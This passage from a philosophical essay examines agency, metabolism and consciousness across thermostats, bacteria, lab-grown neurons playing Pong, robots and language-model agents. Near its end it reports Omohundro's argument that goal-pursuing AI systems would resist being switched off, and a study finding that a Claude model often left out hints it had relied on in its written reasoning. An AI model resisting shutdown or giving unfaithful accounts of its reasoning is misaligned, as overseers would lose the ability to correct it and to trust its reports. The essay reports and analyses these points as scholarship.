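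We can also treat *T* as part of the device's state instead of its rule. The state is then a pair of numbers, (*T*, *R*), and the device always gets the next pair by adding 0.1(1 − *R*) to *T* and then doubling the new *T* to get the new *R*. This takes it from (0.3, 0.6) to (0.34, 0.68) and then to (0.372, 0.744). If the input varies, the device multiplies by the new input instead of by 2, but the instructions stay the same. On this description, the same device with the same outputs has a memory and a fixed rule, so it belongs in Class II.

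We can redescribe Kagan and colleagues' own examples in the same way. Their ordinary memristor multiplies the voltage by a number that depends on *η*, which changes according to the current, the memristor's output. This fits their equations for Class III. They anticipate this objection and answer that the form of the memristor's law and its parameters stay fixed. But the adaptive memristor also follows fixed equations once someone has chosen the targets and speeds of adjustment, so by the same reasoning it should be in Class II with the ordinary one.

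The same difficulty arises with the many modern thermostats that keep a running total of past errors. Kagan and colleagues say a thermostat stays in Class I even if it adjusts its own threshold. But the running total is a memory, which Class I systems lack. If we treat the total as part of the rule, the thermostat belongs in Class III.

Counting slow changes as changes of rule and fast ones as changes of state could fix the description. This matches how Kagan and colleagues built the adaptive memristor, whose adjustments are slower than the memristor itself. But someone would have to choose a cutoff between slow and fast, and memories in a brain last anywhere from a fraction of a second to a lifetime.

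Another approach is to look for a separate part that does the adjusting. Mutant *E. coli* that lack the enzymes CheR and CheB still respond to attractants but can't adapt properly, which shows that responding and adapting depend on different parts of the cell. We learn more about the mechanism from these mutants than from the equations. Still, the ordinary memristor would become a plain resistor if we held *η* constant, so it also has an adjustable part, and we again have to ask whether that part belongs to the rule.

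A researcher could also avoid the question by measuring how much a system's past affects its response. At the start, the toy device responds to an input of 1 with an output of 0.3. After ten steps with an input of 2, it responds to an input of 1 with about 0.48. Both descriptions predict these numbers. We could then measure how long such effects last and how many different responses a system's history can produce. These measurements would give degrees instead of three classes, and they wouldn't depend on what we call a rule. But they wouldn't identify agents, since a scratch also changes how a record plays.

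### Does agency depend on the frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency involves choices of this kind. They work in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. They turn Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions for agency into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice before we can tell whether a system meets it, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

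If a person is holding a stick, we can draw the agent's boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Whether something causes its own actions can depend on which variables our causal model includes. A system that always turns left at a red light and right at a green one is adaptive if we count any change in output, but fixed if we count only changes in how it responds to the same light.

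Goals are the most difficult condition, because we can describe even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, or a rock as wanting to roll downhill. In reinforcement learning, researchers sometimes try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. But any behaviour is consistent with the system valuing every outcome equally, so they need an extra principle, such as preferring simple explanations, to rule this answer out.

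*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can objectively measure goal-directedness in AI systems. Some researchers infer goals from behaviour, while others look for them in a model's internal states. The paper argues that both methods rest on questionable assumptions, for example that we can list all the possible goals in advance.

In a footnote, Kagan and colleagues reply to Abel and colleagues that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it belongs to a perspective and not to the system, so it can't be an objective feature. This explains what they would lose if Abel and colleagues' view were right, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. Kagan and colleagues' own classes also need a frame, because someone has to choose what counts as the rule and what counts as the state.

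But something can depend on a frame and still be real. A passenger walking forwards through a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one to the other. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a way to make such conversions for agency. They admit that their argument is purely philosophical, and that they haven't defined frames mathematically or proved their claim. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. There may be several reasonable places to draw a boundary round a person with a stick, but some boundaries are unreasonable, such as one that includes the person's left ear and a passing cloud.

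They suggest we could choose the frame that best helps us predict or explain what a system does. Dennett's intentional stance and Levin's axis of persuadability already work this way. This test rules out saying that a rock wants to roll downhill, because talk of wanting adds nothing to the physics. But people with different purposes will still get different answers. An engineer may treat a thermostat and its boiler as one system, while someone repairing them may treat them as two.

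Those who see self-maintenance as the root of cognition would object that a living cell already provides much of its own frame. It makes its own membrane, and some changes in its surroundings will kill it whether or not anyone calls survival its goal. Abel and colleagues could answer that we still have to choose the cell rather than the whole body as the system, and survival rather than reproduction as its goal. Even so, we have less to choose for a cell than for a thermostat, since people decide both where the thermostat ends and what temperature it should keep.

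## Whether an artificial agent needs something like a metabolism

A living cell has to keep making itself, which gives it a boundary and a standard of success that a thermostat gets only from people. Whether a machine could get these the way a cell does depends on what we mean by metabolism. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three meanings in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998). She was answering researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the features of living things in computers and robots. Some of them claimed that creatures existing only inside a computer could literally be alive.

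### Using energy, budgeting it and building with it

In the weakest sense, to metabolise is to depend on energy. Every computer and everything inside it does this. The biologist Tom Ray filled a virtual world called Tierra with strings of code that copied themselves, competed for memory and evolved. Some became parasites that used other strings' copying instructions. Ray regarded the strings as a new form of life, and he could point out that they would perish without electricity. But this sense is very undemanding, since an active volcano also depends on energy.

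In a stronger sense of metabolism, each creature has its own limited supply of energy, uses it to act, and stops when the energy runs out. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. They moved around the floor and stopped every so often to recharge their batteries, much as a modern robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock. Boden accepted that such robots metabolise in this sense. A simulated animal doesn't, even if its program keeps separate energy accounts for fighting and mating, because the accounts contain only numbers.

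Of Boden's three senses of "metabolism", only the strongest matches what biologists mean by the word. It includes building and repairing the body. An organism has to make new molecules, store energy for when it is scarce, convert the store into a form its cells can use, and remove waste. No robot that Boden knew of did any of this. She concluded that these robots were *embedded* in the world, because they reacted to it directly, but not *embodied*, because a body in her sense is something a metabolism makes.

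Boden's most instructive case is the computer game "Creatures", whose players raised animals called norns. Each norn had a "brain" of about 1,000 artificial neurons and a "biochemistry" of 255 substances, which the program used to model glucose, poisons and antibodies. This biochemistry was a fairly complete numerical model of a nutritive soul in Dennett's sense. The norns really learned from experience, and some players mourned them when they died. But the computer contained no actual glucose, and Boden denied that the norns were alive.

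Boden did not rule out every kind of artificial life. An engineer might one day create a chemistry, perhaps one without carbon, that built and maintained its own body. Boden was also willing to call a frozen spore alive even if all its chemistry had stopped, as long as it could start again. So switching a machine off now and then need not disqualify it from being alive.

However, her conclusion was about life, and she thought it confusing to call all living things cognitive. One can agree with her that no computer is alive and still expect a computer to think or feel, so the claim that a mind requires a metabolism needs a further argument.

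### How finely to describe what a brain does

Godfrey-Smith argues that functionalism, which seems to make that argument harder, can make it easier, depending on how finely one describes what a system does. On a coarse description, a phone and its owner both remember a number, because both store it and produce it later. Godfrey-Smith agrees that machines really do perceive, learn and remember at this level. But he thinks that a brain also does a great deal at a finer level that a computer doesn't, and that the finer level matters to what experience is like.

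His account of that level starts with the size of the parts. A cell's chemistry takes place in water, at a scale of millionths of a millimetre, where trillions of water molecules strike each larger molecule every second. The cell's working parts are weaker than the forces acting on them. They work by nudging random motion in useful directions, whereas a clock's gears push one another. Brain signals are intertwined with this activity. Nitric oxide, for example, affects how connections between neurons change, but it also drifts freely through the tissue, and blood vessels both release it and absorb it.

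Neurons also change with use. A neuron given the same stimulus several times responds a little differently each time, and Godfrey-Smith regards this variation as raw material for learning. Engineers design computer chips to avoid this variation, because a chip that added two numbers slightly differently after each sum would be defective.

This bears on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose a silicon device copies everything a woman's brain does, and a switch transfers control of her body between the two. Her behaviour stays the same however often someone flips the switch. If silicon couldn't support experience, her experience would stop and start without her remarking on it. Chalmers finds that absurd and concludes that the material makes no difference to whether there is experience. Godfrey-Smith replies that a device made of ordinary computer parts couldn't do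 everything her brain does. Its timing would differ, as would the way it varied from one occasion to the next, so her behaviour would change too. The same applies if surgeons replace her neurons one at a time.

The reply shows that the thought experiment assumes more than it seems to, but not yet that the differences matter. A strong coffee also alters the timing of a person's neurons, and nobody thinks it gives them a different kind of mind. Godfrey-Smith needs a way to tell which fine details shape experience, and constant change through use is only a possible criterion. Engineers could also program a computer to change in this way, as he acknowledges, though it would then be imitating just one of the many features of living tissue.

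He concludes only that we have no reason to think a computer of the usual kind would have experiences much like ours, which leaves open whether it might have experiences of other kinds. He also allows that people could build something with the right sort of living activity, but he expects them to get there by a different route from present work on AI and robots.

### Seth's case for biological naturalism

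The British neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a broader case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He uses *biological naturalism* to mean the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He separates consciousness from intelligence, which he takes to be a matter of what a system can do, so he can accept that a very intelligent machine might feel nothing.

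Part of Seth's case is an argument against *computational functionalism*, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. This view is narrower than functionalism in general, because a system may do things that are not computations, such as digesting food. Software can run on many different machines because engineers keep it separate from the hardware. Seth doubts that anyone can separate a brain's activity from its upkeep in this way. He cites a study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels which suggests that neurons sometimes fire to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. Such a spike would reach other neurons as a signal, but it would also help maintain the neuron that fired it.

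Seth draws a further argument from the energy needed to keep software separate from hardware. A computer uses energy to ensure that every 1 stays a 1 and every 0 stays a 0, which is why the same program gives the same result on another machine. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has described an alternative, *mortal computation*, in which the program depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that they can't be spending it on this separation, and that any computing they do must be mortal. This gives more reason to doubt that one could copy a mind onto a chip than to doubt that a chip could have a mind of its own.

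Seth also points out that simulating something doesn't produce it, since nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* answered that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth would agree, because adding is a computation. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or addition, and neither example can settle that.

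Researchers have developed ways of testing whether a higher level of description is self-contained, meaning that lower-level details do not improve its predictions. In a computer that is working properly, for example, knowing the circuit voltages does not improve predictions of what the software will do. Seth suggests applying these tests to brains. If the pattern of firing in a brain predicted its own future just as well without any information about metabolism, his case would be weaker. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) argues that biological naturalists and computational functionalists need shared standards of evidence, and both could accept this kind of test. But if information about metabolism did improve the predictions, that would show only that brains are hard to abstract from, not that consciousness depends on the details left out.

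The positive part of Seth's case rests on *predictive processing*, a theory in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects those guesses when they are wrong. Seth thinks that what we consciously perceive is the brain's current best guess. The brain also makes guesses about the inside of the body, mainly to regulate it, and these predictions can serve as targets. If the brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and the signals indicate a lower one, it can trigger shivering to make the prediction come true. Seth suggests that this regulatory role is why emotions feel good or bad, whereas sights mostly present objects in space.

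Seth connects this to metabolism through the *free energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Free energy here is a quantity that a system can work out from its sensory signals, and it is never smaller than the surprise those signals represent. A fish that keeps its surprises small will tend to stay in water, because being on land is a very surprising state for a fish. Living things also need to manage free energy in the older, chemical sense of energy available to do work. Seth suggests that the two kinds of free energy may in some physical sense be the same, which would make perception continuous with a cell's efforts to stay alive.

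This is the weakest step in the argument, and Seth says that researchers still dispute it. Two quantities can obey similar equations without being the same quantity. Seth also cites Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. This principle connects information with physics, but it applies to computers as much as to living things. Language models also learn by reducing their prediction errors, and another commenter on the same forum post thought that the free energy principle, if correct, makes these models more likely to be conscious.

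Some commentaries on Seth's article address the same point. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the turn to biology but calls Seth's reliance on predictive processing "probably a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. A third reply, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that we are unlikely to find convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and the surprising abilities of very simple systems.

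Kleiner's objection is the most damaging. Seth allows that living things need not contain carbon, so he can't define "living" by its ingredients. If he defines it by what a system does, such as regulating itself or reducing its errors, he has to show that machines don't do the same. His best candidate is self-production, because computers don't make themselves. Self-production is also close to Boden's strongest sense of metabolism.

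### Could something else do metabolism's job?

A functionalist can reply that metabolism matters only because of the jobs it does. It supplies energy, makes some outcomes better than others for the organism, and keeps the brain informed about the state of the body. In a robot, a battery could supply the energy and a gauge could report the state of the body. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), theorists such as Godfrey-Smith and Seth claim that the relevant biological features may in theory be possible in artificial systems but are incompatible with current AI methods. So they and the functionalist may disagree more about how much an engineer would have to build than about what is possible.

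The reply is harder to make if metabolism's job can't be separated from how metabolism does it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses a proposal of this kind about bacteria. A bacterium keeps an electric charge across its membrane, which contains thousands of proteins. When the cell runs short of energy, the charge changes, and so do the shapes of proteins all over the cell at once. According to the proposal, the cell senses its hunger by changing as a whole, and a separate device that measured and reported the charge would not sense it in the same way.

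An old-fashioned torch and a phone differ in roughly this way. The torch's beam dims as its battery runs down, while the phone runs normally and displays a falling percentage. The bacterium is more like the torch. But nobody thinks that a torch feels its battery failing, so this kind of sensing can't be enough for feeling. It might still be necessary, but someone would have to explain why feeling would be absent if a report conveyed the same fact just as quickly and had the same effects on everything else.

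*From cacophony to hierarchy* identifies a form of biological naturalism that draws no sharp line between a functional role and whatever fills it. Teaching slides from Sorbonne Université describe Godfrey-Smith as holding that one can't specify the relevant organisation independently of the biology. If there is no separate role to fill, functionalists can't reply that something else could fill it. But we would then have no way to check whether a machine has what matters except by asking how closely it resembles an organism, and we would need to know which resemblances count.

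In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property computers lack or why it matters. In one version of the view, computers can't reach some level of ability that consciousness requires, because they lack a metabolism or something similar. Each new ability that programs acquire without such a thing weakens that version. In *Computation & Consciousness*, Ruffini thinks that the slogan "consciousness is not computation" relies on an ambiguity in the word "computation". Seth had tried to avoid this by restricting the word to what a standard digital computer does, but the restriction also limits what he can conclude about other machines.

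*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) considers the suggestions that data centres metabolise because they consume energy, and that engineers grow AI systems by training them. It replies that an embryo builds its own body, whereas training only adjusts numbers on unchanged hardware, towards a goal set from outside. Boden's distinctions support the point about hardware. A data centre depends on energy and may budget it carefully, but when a disk fails, a technician replaces it. The point about goals is less secure, because natural selection gave organisms their goals, and Dennett would say that this too is a kind of design from outside. The claim that an organism repairs itself is therefore easier to defend than the claim that its purposes originate within it.

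### A drive that is only a number

Engineers and neuroscientists have tried to supply parts of the missing metabolic layer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides which outcomes earn reward. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, where reward depends on what an outcome does for the body. They wanted to explain why animals value things as they do, not to give a machine feelings.

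Suppose the body has several variables, such as energy and water. Each has a level *h* and a target *h*\*. The *drive*, *D*, measures how far the body as a whole is from its targets:

*D* = (Σ |*h*\* − *h*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The reward, *r*, for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

The numbers *n* and *m* set how sharply the drive grows with distance from the target and how the different needs combine. Suppose *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, energy is at 6 with a target of 10, and water is at its target. The shortfall is 4, and the drive is the square root of 4⁴, which is 16. Portions of food that each add 2 units earn less reward as the animal fills up. The first cuts the shortfall to 2 and the drive to 4, so the reward is 12. The second brings energy to its target and earns 4. The third takes energy past its target and earns −4.

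Needs also compete, so a thirsty animal gets less reward from eating, which matches how animals behave. If the animal is 4 units short of water as well, the drive starts at about 22.6 and the first portion of food reduces it to about 16.5, so the reward is now only 6.1.

Eating two portions earns a total reward of 16 whether the animal starts now or later, so a learner that only added up its rewards would have no reason to hurry. Keramati and Gutkin therefore made later rewards count for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, eating at once is worth 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6, while waiting one step first reduces the total to about 14. They proved that a learner that maximises this discounted reward also minimises its discounted drive over time. One can therefore describe the same behaviour as seeking reward or as staying healthy.

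The theory can also explain why animals act before anything goes wrong. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature. If a signal always precedes an alcohol injection, rats learn to warm themselves up when they notice the signal. This briefly moves their temperature away from its target, but it makes the later drop smaller. Keramati and Gutkin's learner learned to do the same in simulations.

The "energy" in such a simulation is only a number, and if it falls to 0, the program carries on unless someone has written a rule that stops it. The designer could change the target from 10 to 3, and the program would learn to keep "energy" at 3 with no ill effects. Changing a rat's preferences would not make a lower glucose level safe, because its cells need a certain amount whatever the rat has learned to want. If a designer connected the variable to a real battery, as Grey Walter in effect did with his tortoises,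 a badly chosen target would stop the robot without anyone having written a rule for it. But the robot would be undamaged, and recharging the battery would restore it.

### Machines that can be damaged

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thought robots were too sturdy to care about anything. In a 2019 paper on "feeling machines", they proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors and giving them the task of keeping their own bodies within safe limits. They discussed using a rubbery skin containing droplets of liquid metal. When the skin tears, its electrical properties change around the tear, so the robot could detect where it was damaged. They expected such a robot to have something equivalent to feelings, which would tell it how well it was doing.

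They described a design but had not built the robot. The design would make damage real, and its materials would put the robot's sensors in the same danger as the rest of it. However, detecting a tear requires only sensitivity, not sentience. To accept the claim about feelings, one would first have to accept Damasio's wider theory that feelings are how a mind registers the state of its body.

In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a related idea in software. They trained an artificial neural network to recognise pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. Some classes of picture raised the network's rate of learning and others lowered it, so the network could regulate its own capacity to learn by recognising them correctly. When the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which picture, the network with this vulnerability adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage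 was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

This network's mistakes altered the machinery it needed to correct them, whereas a bad score leaves a program working just as it did before. Still, the computer running the network was never in danger. The researchers also decided which pictures would help or harm the network, and they could have reversed the two by changing a line of code.

Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and their colleagues at Columbia University worked on the body instead. Their "robot metabolism", published in 2025, uses bars that have magnets at their ends and can change length. Single bars crawled, joined into flat shapes and then folded into a pyramid with four triangular faces. One pyramid picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which let it move downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots could also take parts from other robots and discard broken ones.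 The researchers let them get help in growing only from robots made of the same parts.

The robot comes closer than the tortoises to metabolism in Boden's strongest sense, because it builds its body from material in its surroundings. But it can take in only finished bars, complete with motors and magnets that people have made. It can't turn raw material into a bar or repair the motor inside one. And a pyramid without its extra bar is slower but in no danger of falling apart, so it doesn't need to grow the way an organism needs to eat.

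No body depends on the learner's needs, so a sensible next step would be to combine the learner with the pyramid, which has a growing body but no needs. A robot that had to find and fit new parts before the old ones wore out, and could detect the wear in time, would meet much of what Di Paolo meant by adaptivity. Its designer would still have chosen its first parts and program, but after that no one could remove its need for new parts by editing a number.

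### Skin in the game

Many people suspect that a machine can't really care about anything because it has nothing to lose. Seth expresses this by saying that living systems have "skin in the game", meaning that they have something of their own at stake, because they constantly maintain themselves at every level down to the single cell.

The investor in the analogy cares about the company because she already cares about her savings, and losing something can't create an interest in it. A candle loses everything by burning, but it has nothing at stake. An organism, unlike a candle, acts to prevent the loss. Even so, people care about many things that don't affect their survival, such as a football result or the fate of a distant forest, and some give up their lives for a cause. Caring may have started with having a body to protect, even if not all later caring is about protecting it.

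*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, tries to explain what else caring requires. It takes up Dennett's late view that a mind has to consist of parts with small agendas of their own, and argues that complex desires must likewise consist of simpler ones. In its example, a company that replaces its accountant still seeks profit, but if several birdwatchers join a walking club, the club's goals change, and its walks may become slower and pass more lakes. The club wants whatever its members can agree on, while the company's employees serve a goal it would have without them. On this view, a body resembles the club, and the game-playing program AlphaGo resembles the company.

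The abstract also argues that goals spread over many parts connect more firmly with the world. A manager can satisfy a demand for profit, at least for a while, by altering figures in a spreadsheet. The walking club is harder to fool because one member wants exercise, another wants views and a third wants company, so someone would have to deceive each of them separately. AlphaGo has a very detailed model of its game but only one thin goal, and the abstract suggests that language models may be similar.

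This is a good reason to think such goals are harder to fake, but it doesn't show that they involve more caring. A program with fifty separate gauges would be harder to fool than a program with one, but all fifty could still be numbers that somebody typed in. The club example has the opposite problem, because its members are people who already cared about things before they joined. It shows how separate cares can combine into one, but doesn't explain where the first of them came from.

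The abstract draws on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who looks for the beginnings of purpose in chemistry. In one of his examples, a set of reactions produces a shell that holds their ingredients together, much as a cell's chemistry produces its membrane. The reactions and the formation of the shell would each soon stop alone, but together they last longer. This helps show how something could begin to work to keep itself going. That is still far from wanting anything, and the abstract doesn't claim otherwise. Because the abstract defines the requirement by what the parts do, a machine made of suitable parts could meet it without being biological.

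The abstract adds that a system indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool and easier to shut down safely, while one with a real stake in them would be more likely to resist. It cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. His argument implies that indifferent systems could be dangerous too. A chess program that could plan about its own power supply might resist being switched off for that reason alone, without caring about chess or about itself.

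## Where thermostats, language models and AI agents fall on the scales

The table uses the same seven questions to compare a simple room thermostat, the bacterium *E. coli*, a person's adaptive immune system, a culture of living neurons that researchers connected to the computer game Pong, and a language model in two settings. In the first setting, the model only answers questions in a chat. In the second, it works for hours as an agent, with tools such as a web browser and a file for saving notes. In both, the model's *weights* are frozen. These are the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, and they determine how the model continues a text.

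An asterisk marks an answer that is open to dispute.

| | Thermostat | Bacterium | Immune system | Neurons playing Pong | Language model in a chat | Same model as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-production | No | Yes | As part of a body | The cells, with a laboratory's help | No | No |
| Norms of its own | No | Yes | The body's | Unclear* | No* | No* |
| Memory | Little or none | A few seconds | Decades | Minutes at least | The text so far | The text so far and saved notes |
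| Change in its own rule | No* | Slight* | Yes | Yes | Unclear* | Yes, through its notes* |
| Trial before action | No | No | Only against attacks on the body | No evidence | Some* | Yes* |
| Use of inherited culture | No | No | No | No | Yes* | Yes* |
| Reach of goals | The room now | Its immediate surroundings | Present infections | The next hit* | The end of the reply* | Hours* |

The only disputed answers for the thermostat and the bacterium are about how much each one changes its own rule. They depend on whether we count the thermostat's running total of past errors, or the tags on the bacterium's receptors, as part of the rule or only as memory. "Slight" is a compromise for the bacterium, which has separate enzymes that adjust the tags.

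The immune system's memory spans a much longer time than its goals do. It can keep a record of measles for 65 years but uses it only when the virus comes back.

### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons grown from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. There were 800,000 cells, according to Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture. The position of the active electrode corresponded to the ball's height, and the pulses came faster as the ball approached. Activity in areas the researchers had chosen as "motor regions" moved the paddle up or down.

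The culture also needed feedback that made a hit better than a miss. The researchers could not reward it with food or praise, so they used the free energy principle, which implies that neurons should act to avoid unpredictable input. After a hit, all the electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second, identically each time. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball set off in a random direction.

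The cultures' rallies grew longer within five minutes of play. Cultures that received information about the ball but no feedback did not improve, and chips without cells served as a further control. This is good evidence that the results of the cells' own activity changed how they fired. It is weaker evidence that they were avoiding unpredictability, because the stimulation after a miss also lasted forty times as long as that after a hit.

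The word "sentience" in the title caused more controversy than the experiment. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that leaves out feeling. Thirty scientists signed a critical letter, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, which reported a widespread negative reaction among researchers. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word in a deflationary sense. They pointed out that work on the free energy principle also uses "surprise" as a technical term, for how improbable a signal is, and suggested that papers include glossaries.

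Most people saw only the headline, and to them "sentience" means the capacity to feel. A glossary would help only those who read the paper. The two sides may disagree more about the word than about the cells, since Kagan himself told Scientific American that the cultures showed no signs of consciousness.

The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, also denied that the neurons were playing Pong. It argued that the game was only a metaphor, since a computer could display the same signals in hundreds of other ways. That is true of the picture on the screen, but the culture's firing affected its next input whatever the screen showed. The reach of its goals is disputed because it is less clear what the culture was trying to do, if anything. It may have been "aiming" at a hit, or only at calmer input, with the hit as a side effect.

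Whether the culture's norms are its own is disputed for a related reason. The researchers chose to follow a miss with unpredictable stimulation, and they could have rewarded misses instead. But they did not give the cells their tendency to change their firing in response to such stimulation. On Dennett's Tower, the culture looks Skinnerian because it tried different patterns of activity and kept those that had better results.

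### What changes in a language model during use

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Each time the model predicts badly, the training program adjusts the weights slightly. Further training favours answers that people or other models rate highly. The weights normally stop changing once the public starts using the model.

In a chat, the model uses the text so far to calculate the probability of each possible next word (or, in most models, piece of a word). Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give the example "A cat is", which a model might continue with "an animal" nine times in ten and with "cute" the other time. The program picks a continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. The computer also stores some intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations, but it could recompute them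 from the text.

The text a language model reads grows during a conversation, while its weights stay the same. If the user starts a new chat and nobody has saved the old one, the model is as it was before. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who still has his old knowledge but can't form new memories, so he relies on notes and photographs.

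One could therefore put the model in Class II of Kagan and colleagues' hierarchy, which is for systems with a memory and a fixed rule, by treating the weights as the rule and the text as the memory. But the text can also change how the model treats later text. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil imagine a model that has never learned to multiply. Once a user tells it that "multiply 3 and 4" means adding up four threes, it can multiply other numbers too. The model's own output can have the same effect. If it writes that it will answer in French from now on, its later answers will probably be in French. If we count the text as part of the rule, the model's output changes its rule, which puts it in Class III.

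Kagan and colleagues don't analyze language models, but they put recurrent neural networks in Class III. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and if its weights are frozen, that state changes according to fixed equations, much as a language model's text does. It would therefore be inconsistent to put the recurrent network in Class III and the language model in Class II. If Class III includes only networks that are adjusting their weights, neither belongs there once its training stops.

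The case for Class III is stronger when the model works as an agent and saves notes. Suppose it breaks a program by forgetting to test a change, then writes "always run the tests first" in a file that it reads at the start of every session. The note will affect later sessions, when the text of this one is gone. We can measure the note's effect by deleting the file, much as biologists study bacteria that lack the enzymes for adapting. Someone could still object that the weights are the real rule and the notes are only more input. Either way, Class III is at most a necessary condition for agency.

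### Does a language model plan ahead?

There is evidence that a language model can look ahead even though it produces one word at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it". The model produced a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that before it wrote any of that line, it had internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and to "habit", another possible rhyme. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added activity for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

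Changing the activity changed the whole line, so the activity was helping to produce it. But the researchers examined a small model on short tasks, and they had to use a simplified stand-in for parts of the model. They said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other evidence comes from models that developers train to work through a problem in written steps before answering. These steps often include a failed attempt followed by a better one, but they are not always a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

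The limits of this planning are also in dispute. Barandiaran and Almendros mention a 2025 Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models failed at harder versions of puzzles. Critics replied that much of the failure came from how the answers were scored and from limits on how much the models could write.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

Barandiaran and Almendros warn that an AI agent's small errors can accumulate when nobody is there to correct them. They imagine a system that is 98 per cent accurate but bakes a cake with eggshells and salt in it and puts it in the fridge. If each step in a task has a 98 per cent chance of success and one mistake ruins everything, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can have a much better chance.

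Also in 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how long a task could be before models usually failed at it. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about 50 minutes. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and it has continued to grow since the study.

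Kwa and colleagues note that the 50 minutes is how long the task takes a person, and the agent might need much less. A success rate of 50 per cent is too low for most jobs, and for a success rate of 80 per cent, the task length fell to about 15 minutes. Most of the tasks had clear instructions and results that could be checked automatically, and agents did worse on messier tasks that were more like ordinary work.

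A task can also be long without its goal reaching far ahead. A postal worker may sort letters for eight hours without thinking beyond the next one. We could test how far an agent's goal reaches by using Levin's idea of disturbing something and seeing whether the system corrects it. Suppose an agent prepares a file that it will need at the end of the job, and we delete the file while the agent is busy with something else. If the agent checks for the file and makes it again, its goal reaches beyond the present step. If it carries on, it may have been following a list of instructions.

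"Hours" is therefore a plausible entry for the agent in the table, but a long task alone doesn't prove it. The same doubt applies to the model in a chat. The rhyming experiment shows that what the model writes can depend on a word several words ahead. The experiment fits both the view that this word is a goal and the view that the model is only predicting how a poet's line would end.

### Popperian, Gregorian or neither

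A Popperian creature rejects bad options before acting on them. The rhyming model comes close to this, since it had two possible endings available before it wrote either. Having learned from text doesn't rule it out, because Dennett counted as Popperian a pilot who had only read about emergencies. But the experiment doesn't show the model rejecting an option because of what would happen in the world.

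Agents are better examples. An agent can write three versions of a program, run them on a copy of a company's data, and install only the one that works. It discards the two faulty versions before they can harm the company. This is clearly trial before action if only the installation counts as action. If running a test counts too, the case is less clear, because the agent is then learning by trial and error in a safe place, whereas a Popperian bird does its testing in its head. The distinction may not matter much in practice, but it makes the table's answer open to dispute.

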